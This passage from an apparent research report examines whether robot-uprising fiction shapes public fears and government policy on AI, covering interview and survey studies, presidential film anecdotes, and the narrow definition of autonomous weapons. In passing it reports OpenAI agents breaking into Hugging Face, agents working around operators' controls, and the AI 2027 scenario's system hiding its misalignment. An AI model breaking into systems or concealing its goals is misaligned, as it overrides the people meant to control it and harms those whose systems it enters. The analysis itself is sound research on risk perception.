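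They asked each student to describe a very bad future involving robots and AI, and a very good one, without considering how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student thought would actually happen.

Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, dictatorships run by machines, people with nothing left to do, and people cut off from one another. Many first thought of *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand and left the interviewer to fill in the rest, including one student who answered only "Like the Matrix!"

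Students described good futures briefly and vaguely, saying that health care and schools would be better or that robots would do the cooking and washing-up. The most common theme was ease. Hardly anyone could name a film, and the few titles mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think the students wanted a better future but had no ready-made story for it.

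Most of the students did not expect the bad future shown in the films to arrive. Only two of the 60 called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously. Those who thought the dramatic scenarios could happen typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they became more hopeful about AI.

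The interviews also show why people's accounts of what influenced them should be treated with care. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up unprompted. Some who had never seen the films knew the plots from friends and internet jokes. In Young and Carpenter's survey, few people mentioned science fiction when explaining why they feared autonomous weapons. Young and Carpenter took this as a sign that the fear came mostly from the weapons themselves. They may be right, but people do not always know where their ideas come from. Conversely, someone who mentions *The Terminator* may have had the worry first and used the film to express it.

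Films mattered less in the second round of interviews. Students who had used ChatGPT or an image generator talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers, and several said their views had changed over time. This fits the ease-of-recall account, because the students now had real examples to draw on. However, Vicsek and Pinter compared different groups of students in different years, so part of the change could come from who took part or from the news at the time.

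Sixty students in one city cannot stand for the public, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge. Two features of the design also limit what the interviews can show about the fictional archetype:

- The interviewers asked about robots and AI together. A question that mentions robots invites an answer with robots in it, so the interviews cannot show what students would have pictured if someone had asked them about software alone.
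- There was no comparison with another subject. If the same students could describe a ruined climate more vividly than a healthy one, science fiction about AI would not be the explanation. One student remarked that bad futures offer more potential for drama, which is true of stories on any subject.

Vicsek and Pinter propose backcasting as a remedy, in which a group first agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps to get there. They cite an exercise by Köves and colleagues (2025) in which AI experts produced a detailed vision of AI linked to well-being, nature and justice. They want the results of such exercises to reach schools, the media and policy debates, and they accept that the method will change little if its visions stay among experts. The evidence for backcasting is thin, since an exercise with experts cannot show that it helps people who struggle to imagine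 a good future.

Backcasting would also do little to help people recognise threats, because it improves their picture of good futures. To recognise a misbehaving software agent, they need a realistic picture of what could go wrong. Chubb and colleagues (2024), whom Vicsek and Pinter discuss, come closer to meeting this need. They argue that realistic stories about AI are missing and call for more of them. Vicsek and Pinter put more weight on ambitious, hopeful stories.

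### What people expect

The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger studied how people in Britain thought about biotechnology and concluded in 2010 that most of them did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen. In earlier focus groups on emerging technologies, Hughes and Kitzinger found that people used fiction mainly as a metaphor or illustration and less often as a source of facts.

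Vicsek and Pinter's students behaved in much the same way, and the two accounts are compatible, because people can know that a story is invented and still have no other story to tell. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that because people regard the uprising as fiction, they may dismiss a real concern about AI for sounding like a film. This complicates the archetype hypothesis, which says that people overlook a threat because it does not resemble the film. An accurate report of software agents working around their operators' controls could lose credibility in this way. Vicsek and Pinter drew this implication from their interviews but did not test it.

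Ratings of likelihood show more directly what people expect. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 German adults with 119 academic AI researchers, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements from a list of 71 about what AI would do within ten years. On the scale below, −100 means "will not happen" and +100 means "will happen".

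| In ten years, AI ... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 |
| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | −51.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +13.0 | +66.7 |
| supervises our private life | +55.6 | +61.1 |
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 |

On average, the German public thinks AI is somewhat unlikely to become hostile. It considers criminal misuse of AI far more likely, and rated only self-driving cars as more probable among all 71 statements.

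The differences between the columns are consistent with fiction shaping what the public fears. Compared with the experts, the public finds the outcomes shown in films less far-fetched, and it finds a less dramatic harm, AI that favours certain groups, much less likely. But the public's ratings are also closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' on most of the 71 statements, which could explain these differences without any influence from films. Someone who has no idea and answers near the middle will look more worried about extinction than an expert, and less worried about bias. Even the public's rating for loss of control, which looks like a clear break with the experts, is close to the public's average of +12.7 across all the statements.

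The experts are not a reliable standard either. They were volunteers with a median of five years' experience, and they answered before the incidents of 2026. Their low rating for loss of control seems less justified after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The public therefore has a vivid story about hostile robots and mostly doesn't believe it. People readily name surveillance, crime and lost jobs when a researcher offers a list, and Vicsek and Pinter's later interviewees raised misinformation and unfair decisions without one. But these worries have no familiar story attached, so nobody can say "like the Matrix" about a biased hiring program, or about a thousand agents altering files, and expect the listener to fill in the rest.

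### Whether anyone would notice

None of these studies measures whether people fail to notice a software threat. The closest evidence is on whether they recognise software as AI. Nader and colleagues describe a US survey in which most people knew that virtual assistants and driverless cars use AI, but did not think that Google Search, Netflix recommendations or Facebook's photo tagging did. In their own survey, 77% of people counted digital assistants as AI and the same share counted self-driving cars, but only 47% counted recommendation systems, and 35% wrongly counted wireless networks.

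Nader and colleagues conclude from the earlier survey that people are less likely to detect AI when it works in the background. That would make diffuse agents harder to spot, but fiction need not be the cause, because companies rarely draw attention to the AI inside a search engine. People can also recognise a danger without knowing that AI is involved, as when an office worker sees a program deleting the wrong files.

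To measure noticing, researchers would have to give people a task rather than a questionnaire. They could show reviewers 100 activity records in which agents misbehave and 100 harmless ones, and count both misses and false alarms. Suppose that a calm reviewer flags 60 of the bad records and 20 of the harmless ones, while a nervous reviewer flags 80 and 40. The nervous reviewer catches more, but is no better at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for such tasks, measures that ability as

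d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For both reviewers d′ is about 1.1. The nervous one is simply readier to raise the alarm.

Opinion surveys are at best a rough guide to people's readiness to call an AI dangerous. So are experiments on whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms, since they measure concern. The archetype hypothesis is about people's ability to tell dangerous AI from harmless AI. If it is right, d′, which measures that ability, should be lower for bodiless agents than for robots doing equivalent damage, and the difference should be largest among people whose idea of dangerous AI comes mainly from films. A film that made people more nervous about AI in general would raise their readiness but might not change their ability.

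## Have films and scenarios changed what governments do?

Stories about dangerous computers have reached the White House at least three times, and each time the danger was software. One film probably led the US government to review its computer security sooner. A second film and a written scenario added to the worries of a president and a vice president, with no clear effect on policy. These cases are evidence against the simple form of the archetype hypothesis, which holds that officials absorb a picture of hostile robots and then prepare for robots.

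### Reagan and *WarGames*

Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film about a teenage hacker and a military computer, within days of its release in June 1983. On 8 June he met with some cabinet members and members of Congress. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, quoted in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan*, Reagan put down his index cards and asked who had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot.

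Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the most senior officer in the American armed forces, whether such a break-in was possible in real life. According to Kaplan (2016), Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The question set off a series of memos and studies across the government. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers.

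The sequence is unusually clear, since a president asked a question, a named officer answered it, and a directive followed. But Vessey could hardly have answered within a week if people in the Pentagon had not already studied the problem. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned that outsiders could get into shared military computers. President Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Defense Department had opened a computer security centre in 1981. The writers of *WarGames* had consulted Ware, so part of what reached Reagan through the film was a warning that Ware's task force had given 13 years earlier.

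Real hackers also made news while officials were still working on the directive. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film may explain why the review began when it did, but the government had other reasons to finish it.

In *WarGames*, an outsider gets into a computer, and the computer then tries to win a war that it cannot tell from a game. The government responded only to the first of these dangers. Reagan's question, as Kaplan explains it, was whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers, and NSDD-145 lists foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as the people who might exploit weak systems. Officials recognised the part of the story that resembled spying, a threat they already knew. That is roughly what the archetype hypothesis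 predicts, although the familiar threat came from the Cold War and not from science fiction. The choice was also sensible in 1983, when people could break into computers but no computer had goals worth worrying about.

### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David before he signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The film's villain, a bodiless AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, *Biden signing new AI order*, 2023).

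Reed's remark implies that Biden may well have been worried before, and the same article gives several reasons why he would have been. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and he learned that software could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. In June he met civil society groups in San Francisco to talk about AI, before the film opened in American cinemas.

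The order's contents can also be explained without the film. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and it told agencies to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content and to work on privacy, civil rights and workers' rights. Boak and O'Brien trace the labelling to Biden's concern about fake images and cloned voices. The order's definition of the most powerful models does bring the Entity to mind, because it mentions systems that could evade human control through deception. But AI safety researchers had written about that possibility for years, and the administration had been consulting people in the field for months.

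Reed was in a good position to know what influenced the order because he led its creation, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. But he was also promoting it that week, and Biden's alarm at a Tom Cruise film makes a better story than his fourth meeting on AI. The same profile gives more weight to Biden and Reed's shared belief that large technology companies had become arrogant and that Washington had let them.

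Whatever the film added to Biden's concern, his order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He later signed his own AI order, which includes a 30-day review period, as Hashim notes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In it, an American company builds AI systems that can do AI research, China steals one of them, and a later system hides that it is misaligned. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the story's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and say that millions of people have read the story.

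This story comes closest of the three to depicting diffuse agents. The dangerous AI is a program that runs as hundreds of thousands of copies inside data centres, and robots matter only late in the plot. But the copies work together towards one goal, so the reader is again following something like a single villain with a plan.

One of its readers was Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, a former guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, adding that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange at length in *AI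 #117*.

The worries Vance raised were all about software. He talked about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, the end of cybersecurity, so that no bank account would be safe, and AI disrupting communications in space. He did not say that any of these came from *AI 2027*, and he disagreed with it on one central point. The scenario describes explosive change within a few years, while Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy, with truck drivers keeping their jobs and getting more sleep.

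After the interview, some people who worry about AI risk were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Others thought he had mistaken a warning about losing control of AI for one about losing a race with China. The scenario can be read either way, because the race drives its plot. But American officials had treated China as their main rival long before 2025, so Vance probably had that concern before he read the scenario.

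No law or directive is known to have resulted from *AI 2027*. Its authors also run a role-playing exercise based on the scenario, which begins in April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman programmer and China has a stolen copy. The *AI 2027* website lists congressional staffers among past participants, along with journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. Playing may influence people more than reading the scenario does, since players have to make decisions, but nobody appears to have checked whether staffers acted differently afterwards.

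RAND has used an exercise that fits diffuse agents better. Participants first advise the president on a cyberattack that the government cannot attribute to anyone. About a week later in the game, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive. In the first round the players, like naive prey, do not know what kind of threat they face. The organisers then tell them, so the exercise gives them practice in responding to such agents but very little in recognising them.

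In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a hopeful counterpart, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario resembles the backcasting that Vicsek and Pinter recommend. It is too new for anyone to say whether officials will use it.

### How far to trust the anecdotes

All three stories reached the public because somebody found them worth telling. An aide or journalist will remember a president who took a film seriously and turned out to be right. Nobody is likely to tell a reporter about an official who ignored a report on misbehaving software because it did not look like *The Terminator*, and the official might not know that this was the reason. The anecdotes therefore show that people in power can take stories about software seriously, but not how often the image of robots leads them to overlook a threat.

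There is also no control case, a government in the same position whose leader had not seen the film. The closest comparison for Biden is what other governments did in 2023. The European Union had been working on its AI law for more than two years, China had already set some rules, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. Since these governments were acting anyway, American policy would probably have moved in the same direction without the film, though perhaps with a little less urgency from Biden.

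The cases also leave out weapons policy, where campaigners have used the killer-robot image on purpose and where it may have mattered more.

### Fiction in legislative debate

Lawmakers sometimes use films about rogue AI to argue for laws. One of the clearest examples is a June 2025 opening statement by Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He showed two clips. The first was a news report of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. The second came from *The Matrix* and showed, in his words, "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He then explained artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

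The law he described would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people, and has nothing to do with robots. In the same speech he complained about a therapy chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, sending Americans' data to China. One witness, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, described dangers from superintelligent AI that don't involve robots: it could wreck power grids, design viruses and empty bank accounts. Members took up his warning. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling Beall that his testimony presented superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats.

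The hearing transcript lists Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, among the members present. A year later he and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article on Lieu's website, shows that they proposed it after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Someone who knew only about the hearing could credit *The Matrix* for the bill and have a fourth anecdote. The incident is a much better explanation, but it is available only because the incident was public. When the real cause is a classified briefing or a private conversation, the film may be the only part of the story that outsiders hear.

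In September 1983, a US House subcommittee opened a hearing on computer security with a clip from *WarGames*, and a House report on the first federal computer-crime law cited the film as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. In Britain, the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee used fiction more deliberately. It invited three novelists, Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton, to give evidence as writers of science fiction. Three novelists are less likely than one film clip to leave a committee with a single scenario in mind.

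No well-known study has counted references to fiction in legislative debates about AI. The best count, in Mulkay's *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research* (1996), covers the British debate over experiments on human embryos. That debate ended in 1990, when Parliament allowed a restricted form of research. Supporters of the research, including Robert Edwards, a pioneer of test-tube babies, said that *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World* had frightened their opponents, and Mulkay checked this claim.

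- In five major parliamentary debates between 1984 and 1988, opponents openly used science fiction four times, twice with *Frankenstein* and twice with *Brave New World*.
- Supporters of the research used it more often than that, usually to suggest that the other side had confused fiction with fact.
- Of 85 press items from the six months before the final vote, more than 30 strongly opposed the research. One of the 85 made explicit use of science fiction.

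Opponents rarely mentioned Frankenstein, but Mulkay found that their speeches resembled the story. The speeches looked generations ahead, described scientists as powerful and having little respect for the law, and ended in disaster. He thinks this resemblance led supporters to infer that opponents had Frankenstein in mind. The speeches alone don't show whether the resemblance came from fiction, because any argument about a technology's distant dangers has to imagine a future, and a pessimistic one will sound a bit like a horror story.

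This makes it hard to measure the influence of The Terminator by counting how often it is mentioned in debates about AI. Speakers may name the film to dismiss a fear rather than express one, and those it has influenced may never mention it. Something like the pattern Mulkay describes, in which speakers say that fiction has influenced other people, appeared when the House of Lords considered a private bill on AI. The Independent reports that peers heard how Hollywood had fanned fears of AI in the minds of "engineers, computer scientists and super-geeks".

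Mulkay's case also gives reason to doubt that frightening fiction wins arguments. Opponents of embryo research dominated the early debates but lost. In the last months, the popular papers, including some that had earlier printed Frankenstein headlines, ran pictures of happy mothers with healthy babies because the research lobby had become better organised and was supplying the stories. Embryo research is only an analogy for AI, though, and its supporters had the advantage of being able to show real babies.

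### What security officials fear

Surveying officials gives a less colourful picture. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the government. The respondents ranked the top threats from AI as follows.

| Threat to US national security | Share ranking it in their top three |
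|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% |

None of these is a robot uprising, and the last is nearly the opposite, closer to Forster's *The Machine Stops* than to *The Terminator*. Respondents still took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. When the researchers asked them to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology, software and cybersecurity got the most, 22 points, and robotics got close to an even share.

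These people are not typical officials. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Respondents chose from a list, so the survey does not show what they would have pictured without one. Hindsight had little effect on the answers, because the survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

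When the researchers asked what was missing from the country's defences against AI threats, the most common answer (59%) was speed of response. This matches the third level of naivety, a correct response that comes too slowly. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, are less sure that the first level is no longer a problem. They write in their foreword that the experts still cannot agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

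## Did the killer-robot image narrow the rules on military AI?

Military AI is a good test of whether an image from fiction can influence policy, because campaigners and at least one general openly adopted the image of the killer robot. Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Meanwhile, armies have adopted software that recommends targets to people who formally make the decision, but diplomats have paid far less attention to these decision-support systems. The remit of the talks and military secrecy explain more of this difference than the killer-robot image does, though the image may have contributed.

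### The campaign and the general

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, used films to introduce the subject. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in February 2014, she wrote a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". That May, delegates from 87 countries attended the first UN expert meeting on these weapons, in Geneva. Charli Carpenter also attended and, for Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), photographed the science fiction imagery on display.

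Carpenter then studied how the campaign used fiction, interviewing leading campaigners and observing their events for *Rethinking the Political/-Science-/Fiction Nexus* (2016). She built on "constitutive" theories, in which fiction matters because it supplies the shared meanings people use to argue about a policy, whether or not it pushes them towards one side. Interviews are better suited to studying how campaigners use fiction than to finding out whether they would have chosen a different target without the robot image.

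Carpenter thinks the term "killer robots" influenced press coverage of the campaign, although neither her survey nor her later experiment with Young found that it changed public opinion. The image therefore probably influenced which military technology people discussed.

The campaign's best-known film is less like *The Terminator* than its name suggests, because the killers are small drones that look nothing like people and have no wishes of their own. The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 and showed it at the UN talks in Geneva. In the film, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

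The plot also depends on something close to decision support. The executive explains that the weapons can find an enemy through data, even a hashtag, and the murdered students had shared a video exposing corruption. The software that picks the victims matters as much as the drone, but the audience sees the drone, and the campaign wanted governments to ban drones that strike on their own.

In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, called the worry a "terminator conundrum", according to the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). He asked what would happen when a vehicle could kill and had an intelligence of its own, and how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind". Breaking Defense illustrated its story, *‘The Terminator Conundrum’*, with a still of a robot army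 from *Terminator 3*.

In the same conversation, Selva said he would accept AI that could "mine all of the data that we have about an opponent" to help commanders make better decisions. He would even accept a weapon that learned for itself what a target looks like and then identified one, as long as a human decided whether to attack. That was "about how far as I'm willing to go at this point". *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) reports him repeating in August that humans would always be part of the decision. He also wanted to examine which laws might stop anyone from building weapons that make that decision themselves, though the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'* quotes him telling the same audience that "there will be violators".

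Selva's limit separated the dangerous machine from target-finding software. It is the clearest example of the killer-robot image appearing alongside a relaxed view of decision support, but it does not show that the image caused the view. An officer who had never seen the film could draw the line in the same place, because the laws of war hold people responsible for attacks. A human decision is also a safeguard if the human has the time and information to say no.

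### Software that suggests targets

A decision-support system can describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend an action, such as attacking a particular building. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, place both technologies in a simplified targeting process with four phases:

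1. Commanders set the goals.
2. Staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces find and attack the target.
4. Staff assess the results.

Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support systems already work in the second, third and fourth, and may one day help with the first. Software may already have determined which targets people considered by the time a pilot or a drone is involved.

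The American military began Project Maven in 2017, the year after Selva's remarks, to analyse drone video with machine learning. It has since grown into a system that combines many kinds of data and highlights possible targets. *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Nadibaidze, 2024) quotes the head of the agency that runs Maven, who called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Ukraine uses programs, sometimes called "artillery Uber", that combine radar, drone footage and other sources and send Russian positions to its artillery crews in real time.

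Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems changed the debate. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza. The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour days, and at a 10% error rate about 3,700 of the names would be wrong.

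The Israeli army disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts examine each target independently. Nadibaidze, who relies on the published reports, thinks both systems may have started as databases but appear to have become tools for validating targets. The dispute is therefore largely about how officers used the software.

The main danger of decision-support software is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms nobody until a person believes it and acts. That extra step protects civilians only as well as the person judges the software's output. Carpenter, whom Nadibaidze quotes, worries about "transforming human operators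 themselves into 'killer robots'", which extends the campaign's image to the software.

### Why the definition leaves the software out

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a single system, made up of at least one weapon and other technology, that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in at any of these stages.

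A system must meet every part of the definition. A program like Lavender, as Abraham describes it, identifies and selects people, but it contains no weapon and does not attack anyone. An officer approves the name and other people carry out the strike. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses a shorter definition that covers weapons that "select and apply force" without human intervention. This also excludes the program, because it applies no force.

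The experts did close one possible loophole. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of their talks in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A state therefore could not exempt a weapon by saying it was designed to assist an operator. The table applies the draft and the chair's explanation to four cases.

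| System | Includes a weapon? | Can attack without an operator intervening? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and strikes those it finds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot air-defence system, which has manual and automatic firing modes | Yes | Yes, in automatic mode | Probably in both modes |
| Software that lists people for an officer to approve and a pilot to bomb | No | No | No |
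| Drone that finds and strikes people from such a list, once an officer has approved it | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the chair distinguished between a category of targets, from which the machine picks, and a "specific group of targets" that personnel have determined themselves. A system used against the second kind appears to fall outside the definition. The chair's example was a particular enemy formation that personnel had identified. That example does not settle whether an officer has "determined" a list of names after looking at each for 20 seconds.

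Because the definition leaves out the software, the draft's safeguards do not apply to it. Under these safeguards, states should limit the area, duration and number of attacks, keep human judgement in the process and reduce automation bias. Automation bias is a greater problem for the software than for autonomous weapons, because a person's judgement is the software's only safeguard.

The law still requires a commander who uses a decision-support system to distinguish civilians from fighters and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. But a second set of rules has a similar gap. States that have joined the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is unclear how far this duty covers decision-support software. The ICRC argues that it covers software built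 into a weapon and software that influences how forces use weapons. The gap comes from the 1977 wording, which predates *The Terminator*.

### From 2013 to the November agreement

A 2013 report to the Human Rights Council helped start the UN debate. Blanchard and Bruun note that it rarely mentions AI and concentrates on advances in robotics. Its concerns came from the growing use of drones for targeted killing, so the diplomats had a real machine in mind as well as any fictional one.

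States set up the formal expert group in 2016. The CCW's *Final report* (2025) gives the group's subject as "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". On 4 September 2026, after three more years of work, the group adopted by consensus a set of possible elements for an agreement, as its chair reported in another United Nations (2026) transcript.

On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* (2026) emphasised that the UN had advanced the rules without committing to a treaty, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028 after Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Both reports are right, because the experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will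 be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

Even the weapons that fit the killer-robot image have no new treaty after 13 years. The image may have distracted governments from decision-support software, but it did not produce a quick agreement on robots.

Stop Killer Robots has noticed the wider problem. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) mentions reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza, but the campaign still called for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) urged states not to weaken the definition or reduce its scope. Both organisations had good reason to protect a text that had taken years to negotiate, and reopening it to include software could have broken the consensus.

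### Did the robots hide the software?

Several researchers have criticised the focus on weapons. Nadibaidze wrote in 2024 that it had "overshadowed multiple other uses of AI technologies in the military domain". In the introduction to *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), Klaus argues that it has overshadowed decision support in particular. In an appeal that appears in the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*, legal scholars call the software "largely unregulated and under-scrutinised" compared with autonomous weapons and urgently ask for rules.

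These writers specialise in decision support, so they would be expected to want more attention for it, and none of them measures how much attention it lost. Their complaint is also about autonomous weapons as a topic, not about *The Terminator*. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, does make the connection to fiction, arguing that when American defence officials explain AI through popular culture, they may mask "mundane" uses such as data analysis and decision support. Selva's remarks fit this argument, but the evidence shows only that such masking is possible.

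Blanchard and Bruun think the debate on autonomous weapons has taught diplomats a lot about how people work with automated systems, who is accountable and what the law requires. They think these lessons would also help with decision support systems. Since 2023, governments have discussed military AI more broadly in the UN General Assembly and at a series of summits known as REAIM. A panel described in the Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction* asked why the debate should move beyond the "narrow scope" of autonomous weapons.

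It is also not obvious that the talks should have covered both weapons and decision support. Blanchard and Bruun warn that adding decision support to the weapons forum would mean either handling only the few systems closest to weapons or widening the agenda until the discussion became superficial. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) makes the related point that criticisms of one type of military system do not always apply to another. A rule that requires an off switch makes sense for a drone but would do little about an officer who approves names too quickly.

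### How much fiction could explain

The Geneva text leaves out the software because states asked the expert group to discuss weapons under a weapons treaty, and a list of names is not a weapon. Other arms agreements are limited in the same way. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions bans one kind of bomb but does not regulate how military staff choose targets for other bombs, and its narrow scope did not depend on a film about cluster bombs.

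But the remit cannot explain the wider gap, because the General Assembly and the REAIM summits can discuss any military use of AI. Blanchard and Bruun still found in mid-2025 that no international forum was dedicated to regulating AI decision support.

Secrecy probably accounts for much of the rest. To check whether targeting software is lawful, an outsider would need to know what data it uses, how it ranks people and how long officers spend on each case. Armies rarely reveal such things, and states resist disclosure even in talks about weapons. The draft encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. These objections would apply at least as strongly to a program like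 Lavender, which depends on intelligence about individuals.

The timing also fits secrecy as an explanation. Concern about decision support grew sharply after journalists published accounts from inside the Israeli army, and researchers and campaigners took up the issue within months. This quick response is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public cannot recognise a threat without a robot in it.

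Project Maven fits this explanation poorly because the public knew about it years earlier. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against their company's work on it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Diplomats still focused on weapons for several more years, though the expert group's mandate would have kept them on that subject anyway. Fiction may have contributed by making weapons that act alone seem the natural subject to campaigners and journalists, who had no such mandate.

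The killer-robot image may also have influenced what people consider safe. In these stories, the danger comes when nobody is left to say no, so the obvious remedy is to keep a person in the decision. With target lists, that remedy can make a system look acceptable because an officer clicks "approve", even if the officer knows very little. Selva's limit has this weakness, and so does a definition based on human intervention. But legal requirements for human responsibility also support keeping a person in the decision, so fiction can at most have made an existing idea more vivid.

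Fiction probably explains little of the gap in the treaty text and perhaps some of the delay in public concern between 2017 and 2023. Early campaign records could test whether it contributed to the delay. If campaigners considered target-finding software and dropped it because it lacked a striking image, the killer-robot image narrowed the agenda. If they dropped it because they knew too little about it or had no forum for it, the killer-robot image probably had little effect. Carpenter's interviews come closest to such a test, but she published them before Maven began.

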